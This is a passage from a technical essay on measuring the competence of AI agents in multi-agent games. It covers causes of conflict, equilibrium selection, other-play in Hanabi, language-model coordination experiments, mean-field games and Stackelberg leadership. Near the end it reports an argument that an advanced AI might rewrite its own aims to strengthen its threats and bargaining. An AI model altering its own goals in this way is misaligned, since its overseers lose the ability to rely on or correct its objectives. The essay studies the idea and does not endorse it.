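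The part of their work that deals with causes is Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*. It calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved, and counts agents as rational and intelligent if they maximise their expected payoff. Whether such agents avoid costly conflict is then a question of fact. Clifton considers which causes they could remove if they could prove what they know and bind themselves to agreements:

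| Cause of conflict | Could disclosure and commitment remove it? |
|---|---|
| Private information that agents can't or won't reveal | Yes, if they can prove what they know without exposing themselves |
| No way to bind oneself to a peaceful settlement | Yes, if agreements can be made binding |
| Miscoordination, including incompatible commitments | No, though conditional commitments can help |
| At least one agent loses nothing by fighting, judged by its own aims | No |

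Parties may disclose private information without outside pressure. An armed party in the dispute over 100 would show its weapon to get a better offer, so the others could infer that any party showing nothing was unarmed. This fails if showing the weapon also reveals how to defeat it. Clifton suggests that AI systems could avoid this problem by making copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. Two systems could also commit to a treaty by building a successor designed to carry it out.

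Miscoordination is harder to remove because it can happen even when agents know each other's strength and keep their promises. In Chicken, if each driver thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will yield, both keep going and crash, though each has made the best choice given their beliefs. Fearon's list omits this cause because he assumes that parties will find an efficient equilibrium if there is one, whereas Clifton assumes only that each party maximises its expected payoff. Commitment races are also a form of miscoordination, and more reliable commitments could make them worse. Agents can partly remedy this by committing in layers, so that if their first demands clash they turn to a second bargaining procedure, and so on, but their procedures must still match at some level.

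The last row of the table is not costly conflict in Clifton's sense, since no outcome is better for everyone. Extreme spite could produce such a case. Clifton considers this unlikely but worries about milder spite, which might develop if designers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents. Suppose both parties in the dispute over 100 care only about the margin between them. The costs of fighting cancel out, and each party demands at least 50, so both accept only an even split. If each puts its own chance of winning at 0.51, each demands 51 and they fight. With the same estimates, parties that cared about their own share would still have many splits acceptable to both.

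Clifton also sees three reasons why advanced systems might fail to use disclosure and commitment:

- A system that spends time making itself easier to inspect may fall behind its rivals.
- Systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or examine one another.
- Some facts, such as how willing a whole civilisation is to fight, may be too complex to prove.

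Partial progress could even do harm. Clifton suggests that more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats, which could increase the losses from threats they carry out. He supports this with unpublished modelling by his own organisation, which is a reason to check the effect rather than good evidence for it. His list of causes seems a better guide than the simple optimistic argument, but we can't tell from it how likely any of them is.

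### Fairness, equilibria and prior beliefs

Suppose two companies build agents to bargain for them and agree in advance on what would be fair. The agents can still fail, because different strategies can aim at the same fair result. For example, both companies might think the agents should take turns going first across a narrow bridge, but each programs its own agent to go first on odd days and wait on even days. The agents will meet in the middle on odd days and wait for each other on even days. Either agent would work well with one that waited on odd days and went first on even days. This is an equilibrium selection problem, because the companies chose strategies from different equilibria that have the same fair result.

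The agents' *prior beliefs*, their beliefs before seeing any evidence, can also clash. Suppose a threatener demands something worth 40 to its target and threatens damage worth 100. The target gives in only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat. The threatener estimates that chance at 60% from the public evidence and assumes the target does too, so it commits to the threat. But the target estimates the chance at 20% and refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. If they had the same estimate and both knew it, either the target would give in or the threatener would see no point in making the threat.

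One response, which works when the designers can agree on everything, is that they could give their agents matching strategies and beliefs, or deploy one agent for both companies. On this view, selection problems arise only when agents don't know enough about each other, so it may be more useful to build agents that can cope with unfamiliar partners than to look for the right equilibrium and prior. But people may want several agents so that no single failure is disastrous and no single party has all the power. The designers may also have time to agree only on procedures for the most dangerous disputes. And if they do arrange everything in advance, the peace is evidence of their skill at coordinating, but little evidence of the agents' own ability.

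Designers may also disagree about what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this problem with a game in which two players choose between B and S:

| | Other plays B | Other plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The total payoff is highest, at 5, when both agents play B. Both playing S gives the worse-off agent the most. Using a shared coin toss to choose between these outcomes gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, so this is the Nash bargaining solution. A reasonable principle supports each result, but if one agent insists on B and the other on S, both get nothing.

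Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four repeated environments. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins, had a single obvious way to cooperate, while the game above and a modified coin game had several. They used one learning method that takes account of how the other player learns, and another that resembles tit-for-tat, cooperating according to a chosen standard of fairness and punishing departures from it. They then compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately.

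Where there was one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually still cooperated. In the other two environments, they did slightly worse if they had the same standard of fairness and much worse if they had different ones. The scoring was generous, because it gave full marks to any outcome that was best by at least one of the experiment's standards. In the modified coin game, some agents even punished a partner's attempts to be fair, treating them as cheating.

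The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own set, and it punished only real cheating. In the game of B and S, the agents now failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. But flexible agents were easier to exploit, because an agent that accepts either of two standards follows whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. In the game above, a flexible player in the first position gets 2 instead of 4 if its partner accepts only S.

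These were small games in which the agents knew each other's payoffs, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in other settings. But they show that agents can cooperate almost perfectly with the partners they trained with and still do badly with new ones. Flexible agents reach more agreements, but often on worse terms, so even an agent that cares only about its own payoff has to decide how much conflict to risk.

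### Lack of capability or lack of alignment?

Some AI safety researchers think that systems need a third property besides alignment and capability. They call it *inter-agent alignment*, and it concerns how what a system tries to do leads to an outcome once other agents have acted. In a prisoner's dilemma, the outcome can be bad even when both agents are skilful and aligned with their designers.

One objection is that this is just part of capability, since a sufficiently advanced agent would foresee the dilemma and resolve it. Defenders of the third category reply that this rules out counterexamples by definition, because any agent that failed would not count as sufficiently advanced. A stronger objection is that the agent could ask its human overseers for help. If it causes a disaster without asking, it either wasn't trying to do what they wanted or had a strange gap in its abilities.

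Asking for help makes sense when an agent has overlooked something its overseers would notice. But in the dispute over 100, the overseers of an armed party don't know what weapons the other side has either, and they would also put their chance of winning at 0.8. Both agents may then fight with their overseers' full approval. Saying that either lacked capability would assume that capability includes reaching efficient outcomes.

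The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) says that capability failures, including failures of cooperative capabilities, could cause conflict. Calling a conflict a capability failure is reasonable when an agent could have learned to prove its intentions or find a compromise. When no available strategy would have let either agent do better, it seems clearer to attribute the conflict to their situation.

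### Evidence on the factual question

To find out whether more capable agents fight less, we need a measure of ability that doesn't include avoiding fights. We could score agents on planning, predicting others, and their payoffs against opponents with fixed strategies. We could then match them with unfamiliar agents of similar ability and record how often both end up worse off than they would have been under an agreement they could have reached. Matching an agent only with its own copies, or with partners it trained with, would hide the problem Stastny and colleagues found.

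A fall in conflict would indicate greater competence only if the stakes and the costs of fighting stayed the same. If the cost of fighting in the dispute over 100 rises from 10 to 30 each, two parties that both put their chance of winning at 0.8 each demand 50, and they can settle on an even split. They are more peaceful but no better at reasoning or negotiating. Conflict between real systems could likewise fall just because their weapons had become more destructive.

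Experimenters could also vary the causes separately by letting some agents prove what they know, letting others make binding agreements, and letting a third group do both. If conflict between capable agents nearly disappeared in the third group, that would support the hypothesis Dafoe named, at least for agents with those tools. If conflict continued among agents that had no secrets and could make binding agreements, the likely cause would be miscoordination or a preference for conflict. Testing both tools at several levels of reliability would show whether conflict falls steadily as they become more reliable or, as Clifton fears, rises before it falls.

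## Extreme kinds of game in which the definitions nearly agree

Some judgements about competence hold under nearly all the definitions if the agents' interests are completely opposed or completely shared, or if one strategy is better than another whatever the other agents do. The definitions disagree most in mixed-motive games such as Chicken.

### Zero-sum games with two players

John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* covers every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many moves, provided that the players can choose at random. In the notation used for the security value,

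max_s min_o U(s, o) = min_o max_s U(s, o) = v

On the left, the agent picks its strategy s first, and the opponent then picks the reply o that is worst for the agent. On the right, the opponent picks first and the agent gives its best reply. Both orders give the same expected payoff v, called the *value of the game*.

The theorem depends on players being able to choose their moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player that must announce a specific throw in advance always loses to a good reply. If the player can instead announce that it will pick each throw with probability one third, it averages 0 against every reply, so the value of the game is 0.

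Several definitions of competence agree in two-player zero-sum games. The security value is v, and Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that the strategies that guarantee it are the Nash equilibrium strategies. The power to commit gives no advantage, because a player expects the same payoff whether it reveals its strategy first or replies to its opponent's. Joint welfare is the same in every outcome, so there is no joint skill to measure.

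Equilibrium strategies are also *interchangeable*. Suppose a game has one equilibrium in which the agent plays s and the opponent plays o, and another in which they play s′ and o′. Strategy s earns the agent at least v whatever the opponent plays, and o′ holds the agent to at most v. So if the agent plays s and the opponent plays o′, the agent gets exactly v, and neither player can gain by changing strategy. But in Chicken, players who follow different equilibria may crash.

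Since all equilibrium strategies give the same guarantee, it is natural to measure any other strategy by how far it falls short. This shortfall is its *exploitability*:

exploitability(s) = v − min_o U(s, o)

A player that throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A player that always makes the same throw has an exploitability of 1, whichever throw it is. The cycle that distorts ratings therefore doesn't distort exploitability, and measuring it doesn't require choosing a population of opponents.

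Exploitability doesn't predict who will win a particular match, though. The player that always throws paper has an exploitability of 1, yet it beats the player in this example by 0.25 per round.

It can also be hard to calculate, because that requires finding the opponent's best reply. *StratFormer* (2026) uses Leduc hold'em, a form of poker played with a six-card deck, which is small enough for exact answers. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points. Programs such as Libratus, which beat top human players, solve a simplified version and translate the solution back to the full game. Jeary and Turrini explain that the result is only an approximate equilibrium.

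### Weak opponents

Against an opponent that always plays rock, equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors earns 0 per round on average, while always playing paper earns 1. The equilibrium player has zero exploitability but an external regret of 1 per round, so two definitions disagree even in this simple game. Liu, Wu and colleagues (*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, 2022) consider equilibrium play too conservative against opponents of limited rationality, but warn that a best response to an estimated opponent is vulnerable to errors in the estimate. If the opponent switches to scissors, a player that always plays paper loses every round.

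A player can compromise by accepting a limited risk. The table gives the best strategies against constant rock for different limits on the average loss per round:

| Largest average loss accepted | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average against constant rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 43% | 23% | 0.2 |
| 0.33 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

One way to find such compromises is the *restricted Nash response*. The player assumes that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to the player. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that the resulting strategy does best against the predicted one among all strategies whose exploitability is within some limit.

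Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, show that it is possible to exploit weak opponents without giving up any of the guarantee, disproving their own earlier conjecture. According to Jeary and Turrini, the solution depends on *gifts*, which are opponents' strategies that do worse than necessary against some equilibrium strategy. A player that receives a gift has earned more than v on average and can risk the surplus.

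Plain rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts, because all three throws do equally well against the only equilibrium strategy. The player therefore can't depart from equilibrium without some risk, however obvious the opponent's habit is. But suppose the opponent sometimes throws too late and forfeits the round. The player could then proceed as follows:

1. Play the equilibrium strategy and start a tally at 0.
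2. After each round, add the expected payoff of the strategy just used against the move the opponent actually made, and subtract v.
3. Whenever the tally is at least as large as the exploitability of the best response to the opponent's apparent habit, play that best response in the next round.

One late throw brings the tally to 1, so the player can switch to paper. If the opponent keeps playing rock, the tally rises and the player can keep playing paper. If the opponent switches to scissors, the tally falls to 0 and the player returns to the equilibrium strategy. The player's expected total never falls below 0.

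The tally has to exclude lucky wins. Suppose the player uses equilibrium play in the first round, then plays paper if it won and continues equilibrium play otherwise. Against an opponent that plays scissors after losing the first round, the player's expected total is 0 after a first-round win, 0 after a tie and −1 after a loss. The average is −1/3, which is below the 0 that equilibrium play guarantees.

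A low-regret method such as multiplicative weights would also learn to play paper against constant rock, but its guarantee holds only in the long run. In a short match its payoff can fall below v, which the tally prevents.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods need at least one exact equilibrium strategy, which is not available for large forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. This makes the method practical, but a player that starts with a poor strategy gets only a poor guarantee. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) finds that most earlier methods did well at either safety or exploitation, but not both. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses restricted Nash responses, calculates how much each response could lose in the original game, and limits that loss over the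 course of play.

In two-player zero-sum games, then, low exploitability is good evidence of competence against strong opponents. How much risk an agent should take to beat weak ones again depends on which opponents it is likely to meet.

### A third player

Most of this no longer holds with three players, even if one player's gain is always the others' loss. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others.

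All three players choosing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would lose 2. All three choosing tails is also an equilibrium. But if the first player chooses heads and the other two choose tails, the first player loses 2 and would gain by switching. Each player's strategy belongs to an equilibrium, but the combination is not one, so the strategies are not interchangeable.

The guarantee also differs from the equilibrium payoff. Everyone gets 0 in both of these equilibria, but the most a player can guarantee is an average of −1, by tossing a coin. Two players who settle on the same side can take money from the third, so skill at forming alliances also helps a player win. According to Jeary and Turrini, which strategies are optimal is an open question even in very small zero-sum games with more than two players.

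### Common-interest games

If all agents have the same payoffs, we don't have to compare one agent's payoffs with another's. The best joint payoff is well defined, and an outcome that achieves it is always an equilibrium, since no agent could gain by changing its strategy. A team's competence is therefore how close it comes to the best joint payoff.

This doesn't settle how competent each member is. Suppose two friends lose each other in town and can't communicate. Each can go to the café or the station, and both get 10 if they meet:

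| | Other goes to the café | Other goes to the station |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes to the café** | 10 | 0 |
| **Goes to the station** | 0 | 10 |

Two people who always go to the café get 10 each, as do two who always go to the station. If one of each kind are paired, both get 0. Each then has the lowest possible best-response score, although each has a sensible habit that earns 10 with a partner who shares it. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 5 with any partner, but two people who toss coins get only half of what they could. If half the town always goes to the café and half to the station, all three strategies average 5, and a score based on the population can't distinguish them.

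Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, approach this as a problem for designers. Several designers will build agents that have to work together in unknown situations, and they can't agree on what the agents will do in each one. They can agree only on a general method for training them. The usual method is *self-play*, in which an agent trains with itself as its partner:

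π* = argmax J(π₁, π₂)

J is the expected joint payoff, and π₁ and π₂ are the first and second players' parts of the strategy. The weakness is that the two parts can rely on arbitrary conventions that a stranger doesn't know.

*Other-play* replaces the familiar partner with a randomly relabelled one:

π* = argmax E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ is a *symmetry* of the game, a relabelling of its situations, observations and moves that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. E_φ is the equally weighted average over all such relabellings.

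Hu and colleagues illustrate other-play with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever and get a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine, but a stranger trained separately probably settles on another. Other-play shuffles the labels of the nine equal levers, so choosing one of them yields 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. The tenth lever is never relabelled because no other lever has the same reward. Choosing it yields 0.9, so other-play selects it.

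"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination proves that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too, and that no other shared method gives both a higher payoff. The proof assumes that the players have no common names for the moves. This assumption makes the lever example clear, but it excludes much of what people use to find each other, such as the fame of a particular meeting place. If the café and the station are completely symmetrical, other-play can't do better than 5.

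### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Because the five colours are interchangeable, other-play shuffles them during training.

The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and compared their scores with the partners they trained with and with the other 11:

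| Training method | Familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The second addition trains agents to predict whether their own cards are playable. It helped more than other-play did by itself, so other-play accounts for only part of the final score. The failures between self-play agents came from private codes. One agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another read the same hint as telling it to play the second card.

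In a small test, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained with both additions and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. When both agents' teams played the same shuffled deck, the first agent's team scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in 3. This was good early evidence that the benefit extends to playing with people, although the players weren't experts and the researchers tested only one agent of each kind.

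Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents simultaneously, each responding to the agent one level below it. The 2020 team had tried a version of this idea without success. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps other-play but learns a broader set of symmetries, including equivalences that go beyond relabeling.

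Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, test agents with artificial partners trained to imitate people, using more than 100,000 two-player games from a Hanabi website. These are the average scores in two-player games:

| Agent | Average with human-like partners |
|---|---|
| Human-like partners with one another | 22.76 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 |
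| Other-play | 13.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the website's conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told only the state of the game | 5.43 |

*Off-belief learning* trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so that it doesn't read private codes into them. It did nearly as well as the human-like partners without using any human data. Other-play had a median score of 19, so its low average comes from games that collapsed. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 test games.

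Language models seem to have fewer private codes than agents trained only on Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, mostly playing with copies of themselves. The best model scored about 15, compared with more than 20 for expert people. When two different models played together, their score was between what each achieved with its own copies, instead of falling far below both. Better models have since been released, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

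### A game with a safe option

Hanabi requires memory and planning as well as coordination. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) isolate coordination with a much smaller game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without a penalty by leaving a light on or off, or give up 5 to let Bob see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

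Signalling earns 10 whether "on" means cat or dog, as long as Alice and Bob both know the code. If Bob doesn't know it, his guess is worth 0 on average, so with a stranger Alice should give up part of the reward to show him the animal and secure 5.

Pairs of different language models averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat because it treated this as the usual reading, while GPT-5.2 treated a dog as the natural reading of the same light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, reliably chose the safe option. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose to show the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose to show it much less often than GPT-5.2. General ability therefore doesn't reliably predict this kind of coordination.

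When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it showed the animal in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. It now turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Playing with a copy should make the problem easier, since both players could use whichever code seems natural to them.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a shared written rule to avoid any code that they could replace with an equivalent one. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, each playing with a copy of itself, earned 5 every time. But in a ten-round version, where players have time to establish a code, the rule reduced their average totals from 96 and 83 to 50, because the models kept choosing the safe option when they could have learned to do better.

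Other-play and the written rule both help agents that have never met, but only if their designers have agreed to use the same method. Like compatibility, the resulting skill works only with a particular group, so it is narrower than competence with strangers in general.

### Dominated strategies

A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy earns more whatever the other agents do. An agent that knows the payoffs and still plays such a strategy seems plainly incompetent. The better strategy has a higher guaranteed payoff and a higher average payoff against every population, and a dominated strategy is never a best response. We can judge this without knowing anything about the other agents or comparing their payoffs.

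Avoiding dominated strategies is only a minimum standard, because many games, such as Chicken and rock-paper-scissors, have none. The standard also applies to strategies for the whole game, not to single moves. In the game where Row teaches Column to play Right, Up is worse for Row than Down in every round considered separately, but Row earns more in the long run by playing Up.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is strictly dominated. With the payoffs used for tit-for-tat, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A measure of joint skill would still score mutual cooperation highest.

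### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The verdict is less clear if the other player is an exact copy of the agent, which runs the same program on the same information and makes no chance moves of its own. (Two copies of a language model usually fail this condition, because each makes its own random choices.)

The argument for defecting is that the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's. Whatever the copy does, defecting adds 1 or 2 to the agent's payoff. Agents that cooperate with their copies end up with more than agents that defect, but a defender of defection can reply that they merely had more generous opponents, and that each could have got 5 by defecting. Suppose a gene makes people like liquorice and also causes a disease. Learning that you dislike liquorice would be good news, but giving it up wouldn't protect you. On this view, cooperating is likewise only a sign that the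 copy will cooperate.

The argument for cooperating is that the agent can't get the highest payoff, as with two copies in Chicken. The players either both cooperate and get 3 or both defect and get 1. Dominance compares the agent's two moves while holding the copy's move fixed, but the copy's move can't stay the same if the agent's changes. The gene is also a poor comparison, because thinking about the gene doesn't change whether you have it, whereas any reasoning that leads the agent to cooperate leads the copy to cooperate too. Functional decision theory relies on this difference and recommends cooperating with the copy but not giving up liquorice.

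When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, the argument for cooperating seems stronger as a judgement of competence, since no agent in that position could earn more than 3. Even someone who accepts the argument for defecting should build a program that cooperates with its copies, because the designer's choice causes both moves. The remaining dispute is whether the program, once built, makes a mistake by cooperating.

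Most opponents are not exact copies. As with similar drivers in Chicken, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its opponent's should cooperate only if the two choices are likely enough to match. If they match with probability m, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3m and defecting has an expected payoff of 5 − 4m, so the agent should cooperate only if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that considers only what its choice causes should defect whatever m is.

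## Extreme differences and extreme levels of ability

Some conclusions about competence depend on the agents rather than on the kind of game. The other agents may not respond to anything, each agent may be too small to affect the result, one agent may be far more able than the rest, or all of them may be as able as possible.

### Others who do not respond

If the other agents' moves don't depend on what an agent does, they are a fixed environment for it, like the weather for a farmer. The probabilities used in decision theory are then definite, and the agent's competence is again its expected success.

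If Column yields with probability 0.6 in every round of repeated Chicken, whatever has happened before, Row's best response is to dare. External regret and policy regret are then equal, because Column would have made the same moves whatever Row did. The power to commit doesn't help Row, since Column wouldn't react if Row threw away the steering wheel.

Row can also learn such an environment without experimenting, because it sees Column's move whether it dares or yields. Over 100 rounds, there is only about a 2% chance that Column yields in fewer than half, which would mislead a Row that judges by Column's more frequent move.

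The other agents count as unresponsive only if their moves are unrelated both to what the agent does and to how it decides. A fixed rule isn't enough, because tit-for-tat never changes its rule but its moves depend on the agent's. Single-agent theory, such as Legg and Hutter's formula, still applies in that case, but the agent has to plan ahead instead of picking the better move in each round. An exact copy of the agent doesn't meet the condition either, because it makes the same move as the agent, even though it isn't reacting to that move.

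In practice, an agent seldom knows that the others are unresponsive. One Column may always yield, while another yields until Row first dares and then dares forever. A Row that has always yielded can't tell the two apart. If Row switches to daring, its payoff rises from 3 to 4 permanently against the first Column, but against the second, Row gets 4 once and at most 1 in every later round. We also can't infer from a high score against unresponsive agents that an agent can anticipate reactions, because such a test doesn't require it to.

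### Many agents with little influence

When there are very many other agents, an agent may face a nearly fixed environment even if the others respond to what it does. A wheat farmer who doubles their harvest doesn't noticeably change the world price, so they can take the price as given.

The theory of *mean-field games* makes this idea precise. As Djete and Touzi (2026) explain in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, it replaces the many separate opponents with one aggregate, the distribution of everybody's situations and actions. A solution has to meet two conditions:

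1. Each agent does as well as it can, taking the aggregate as given.
2. When all agents do this, their behaviour produces that same aggregate.

Suppose N sellers each choose an output q, which costs q²/2 to produce, and the price P is 12 minus their average output. A seller that takes P as given earns Pq − q²/2, which is highest when q = P. If everyone does this, the average output is also P, so P = 12 − P and the price is 6. Each seller earns 36 − 18 = 18.

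With a finite number N of sellers, taking the price as given is a slight mistake, because one seller could raise the price a little by producing less. The most it could gain is 18/(N(N + 2)), which is 6 for a single seller, 0.15 for one of ten and less than 0.002 for one of a hundred.

The error is usually larger than this because chance also affects the aggregate. If each of 100 agents has an even chance of being in one of two situations, the share in the first typically differs from a half by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, it differs by about 0.5 points. The deviation is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many agents. *Mean Field Games for Renewable Energy Development* (2026) proves a bound of this order on the difference between an energy producer's payoffs in the finite and mean-field games. Djete and Touzi report the same rate for the gain from changing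 strategy alone, so the mean-field strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε going to zero as the number of agents grows.

Most such results limit only the expected gain, averaged over the situations an agent might start in. If one agent in 10,000 could gain 100 and the others nothing, the average gain would be 0.01, although that one agent would be playing badly. Judging individual agents therefore requires a stricter kind of result. Djete and Touzi prove limits that hold for every agent and every starting situation, under stronger assumptions about how smoothly the game depends on the aggregate. Under weaker assumptions, their limits exclude agents with very unusual starting situations.

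The number of agents needed can also grow exponentially with the length of the game. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, study games in which a small change in the aggregate changes payoffs and later situations at most proportionally. They prove that in the worst case, the number of agents must grow at least as fast as 2^H, where H is the number of rounds. Otherwise, an agent that follows the mean-field solution may miss a gain that grows in proportion to H. In the worst case, thirty extra rounds therefore multiply the number required by about a billion.

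This happens because chance imbalances can grow. If an imbalance doubles every round, one that starts at 1% reaches 64% after six rounds, which makes the forecast aggregate useless. If imbalances die out instead, Yardim and colleagues derive an error that grows no faster than H² and still falls as 1/√N. For games without a fixed end, they prove a worst case in which the error falls much more slowly. If each round counts 99% as much as the one before, halving the error may take about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many agents.

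They also prove that finding an aggregate that meets both conditions can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game with many players. An agent's choice may be simple once it knows the aggregate, but someone first has to work it out or observe it.

Nor does good individual play make the joint result good. If every seller in the example produced 4 instead of 6, the price would be 8 and each would earn 24 instead of 18. The sellers miss a quarter of what they could have earned together, however many of them there are, even though each one's own mistake becomes negligible. (Counting the buyers as agents would change this verdict. On the usual measure, buyers gain 18 per seller at the lower price and only 8 at the higher one, so the total is 36 instead of 32.)

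Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, compare the average cost in a mean-field equilibrium with the lowest average cost a central planner could achieve. They find that equilibria are generally inefficient unless the way agents affect one another has a very special form. In one case, every agent bears the same extra cost, which depends only on how the population is distributed. Each agent takes this cost as given and does nothing to reduce it, whereas a planner would. The equilibrium can be efficient from every starting point only if this extra cost is constant.

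A large group of agents may still behave quite differently from an infinite one if its members can observe each other closely. Suppose a million sellers agree to produce 4 each, and to return to 6 forever if anyone breaks the agreement. If everyone can see every seller's output exactly, a single seller can end the agreement. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, find that this influence disappears if agents observe each other's actions with some noise, provided the total noise doesn't fade too fast as the number of agents grows. If the sellers misread one output in a thousand, they will see about 1,000 false violations in every round, and the agreement will collapse immediately. Whether a seller can ignore its own influence therefore depends on both the number of sellers and what they can observe.

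### One agent far more able than the rest

An agent may also have a nearly single-agent problem because it understands the others so well. If A knows exactly how B will reply to each of its strategies, A can treat B's reply as a function r(s) and solve

max_s U(s, r(s))

This is an ordinary maximisation over A's own strategies. Its standard form is the *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader chooses first and a follower sees the choice and plays its best response.

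Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If both choose their output at the same time, each produces 4 in equilibrium, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If A chooses first instead, B's best reply to an output of a is (12 − a)/2, so A earns a(12 − a)/2, which is highest at a = 6. B then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and A earns 18 while B earns 9.

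| Outputs of A and B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (equilibrium when both choose together) | 16 | 16 |
| 6 and 3 (A leads) | 18 | 9 |
| 3 and 6 (B leads) | 9 | 18 |
| 3 and 3 (best joint result for the firms) | 18 | 18 |
| 6 and 6 (both try to lead) | 0 | 0 |

Leading can't hurt A here, because it could always announce an output of 4 and get the 16 it would have had anyway. But A has to be held to its announcement, because once B has settled on 3, A would do better to produce 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. If B foresaw this, it wouldn't believe the announcement, and both firms would be back at 4. To lead, A must therefore be able to influence what B does as well as predict it.

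In repeated dealings, A can do this without binding itself if B is a simple learner. Suppose B always gives the best reply to A's previous output. When A raises its output from 4 to 6, B still produces 4 in the first round, and A earns only 12. From the next round on, B produces 3 and A earns 18. A has recovered its loss by the third round and gains 2 in each later round, and B may never notice that A is steering it.

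If A can predict B's reactions, it can get the best result those reactions allow, though this may not be a large share. Suppose B is an old factory that can only run at an output of 6. A predicts this, chooses its best reply of 3, and earns 9 while the factory earns 18. If A insisted on leading and produced 6 regardless, both would earn nothing. A's superior reasoning therefore gains it 9, but the factory earns twice as much without reasoning at all. Like the driver who has no steering wheel, B profits because A can see that B is committed and can't back out.

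A very able agent might respond by making commitments of its own. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI system might have reason to change its own aims, in a way others can partly observe, to bargain, make promises and threats, and resist blackmail more effectively. This could help against opponents that notice the change and can still adapt, but not against the factory, which can't notice the change or adapt to it.

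Such a change would also complicate the definition of competence. If A came to care only about producing 6, it would count as fully successful by its new aims even when both firms earned nothing. To tell whether the change was competent, we have to judge the result by A's previous aims.

Leadership is more secure when one large agent faces many small ones. A small supplier that refuses to adapt to a dominant firm hardly affects the market, so the firm has little reason to give way. But the small agents may still matter if the large one can react to each individually. In *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) study one large player and many small players whom it can tell apart. They examine two conditions, that observations of the small players are noisy and that the large player's number of possible actions stays bounded as the number of small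 players grows. The second condition would fail if a government could write a separate rule for every citizen.

### All agents at the limit of ability

The *folk theorem* for repeated games shows that perfect reasoning by every agent does not guarantee a single predictable result. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anybody had published it.

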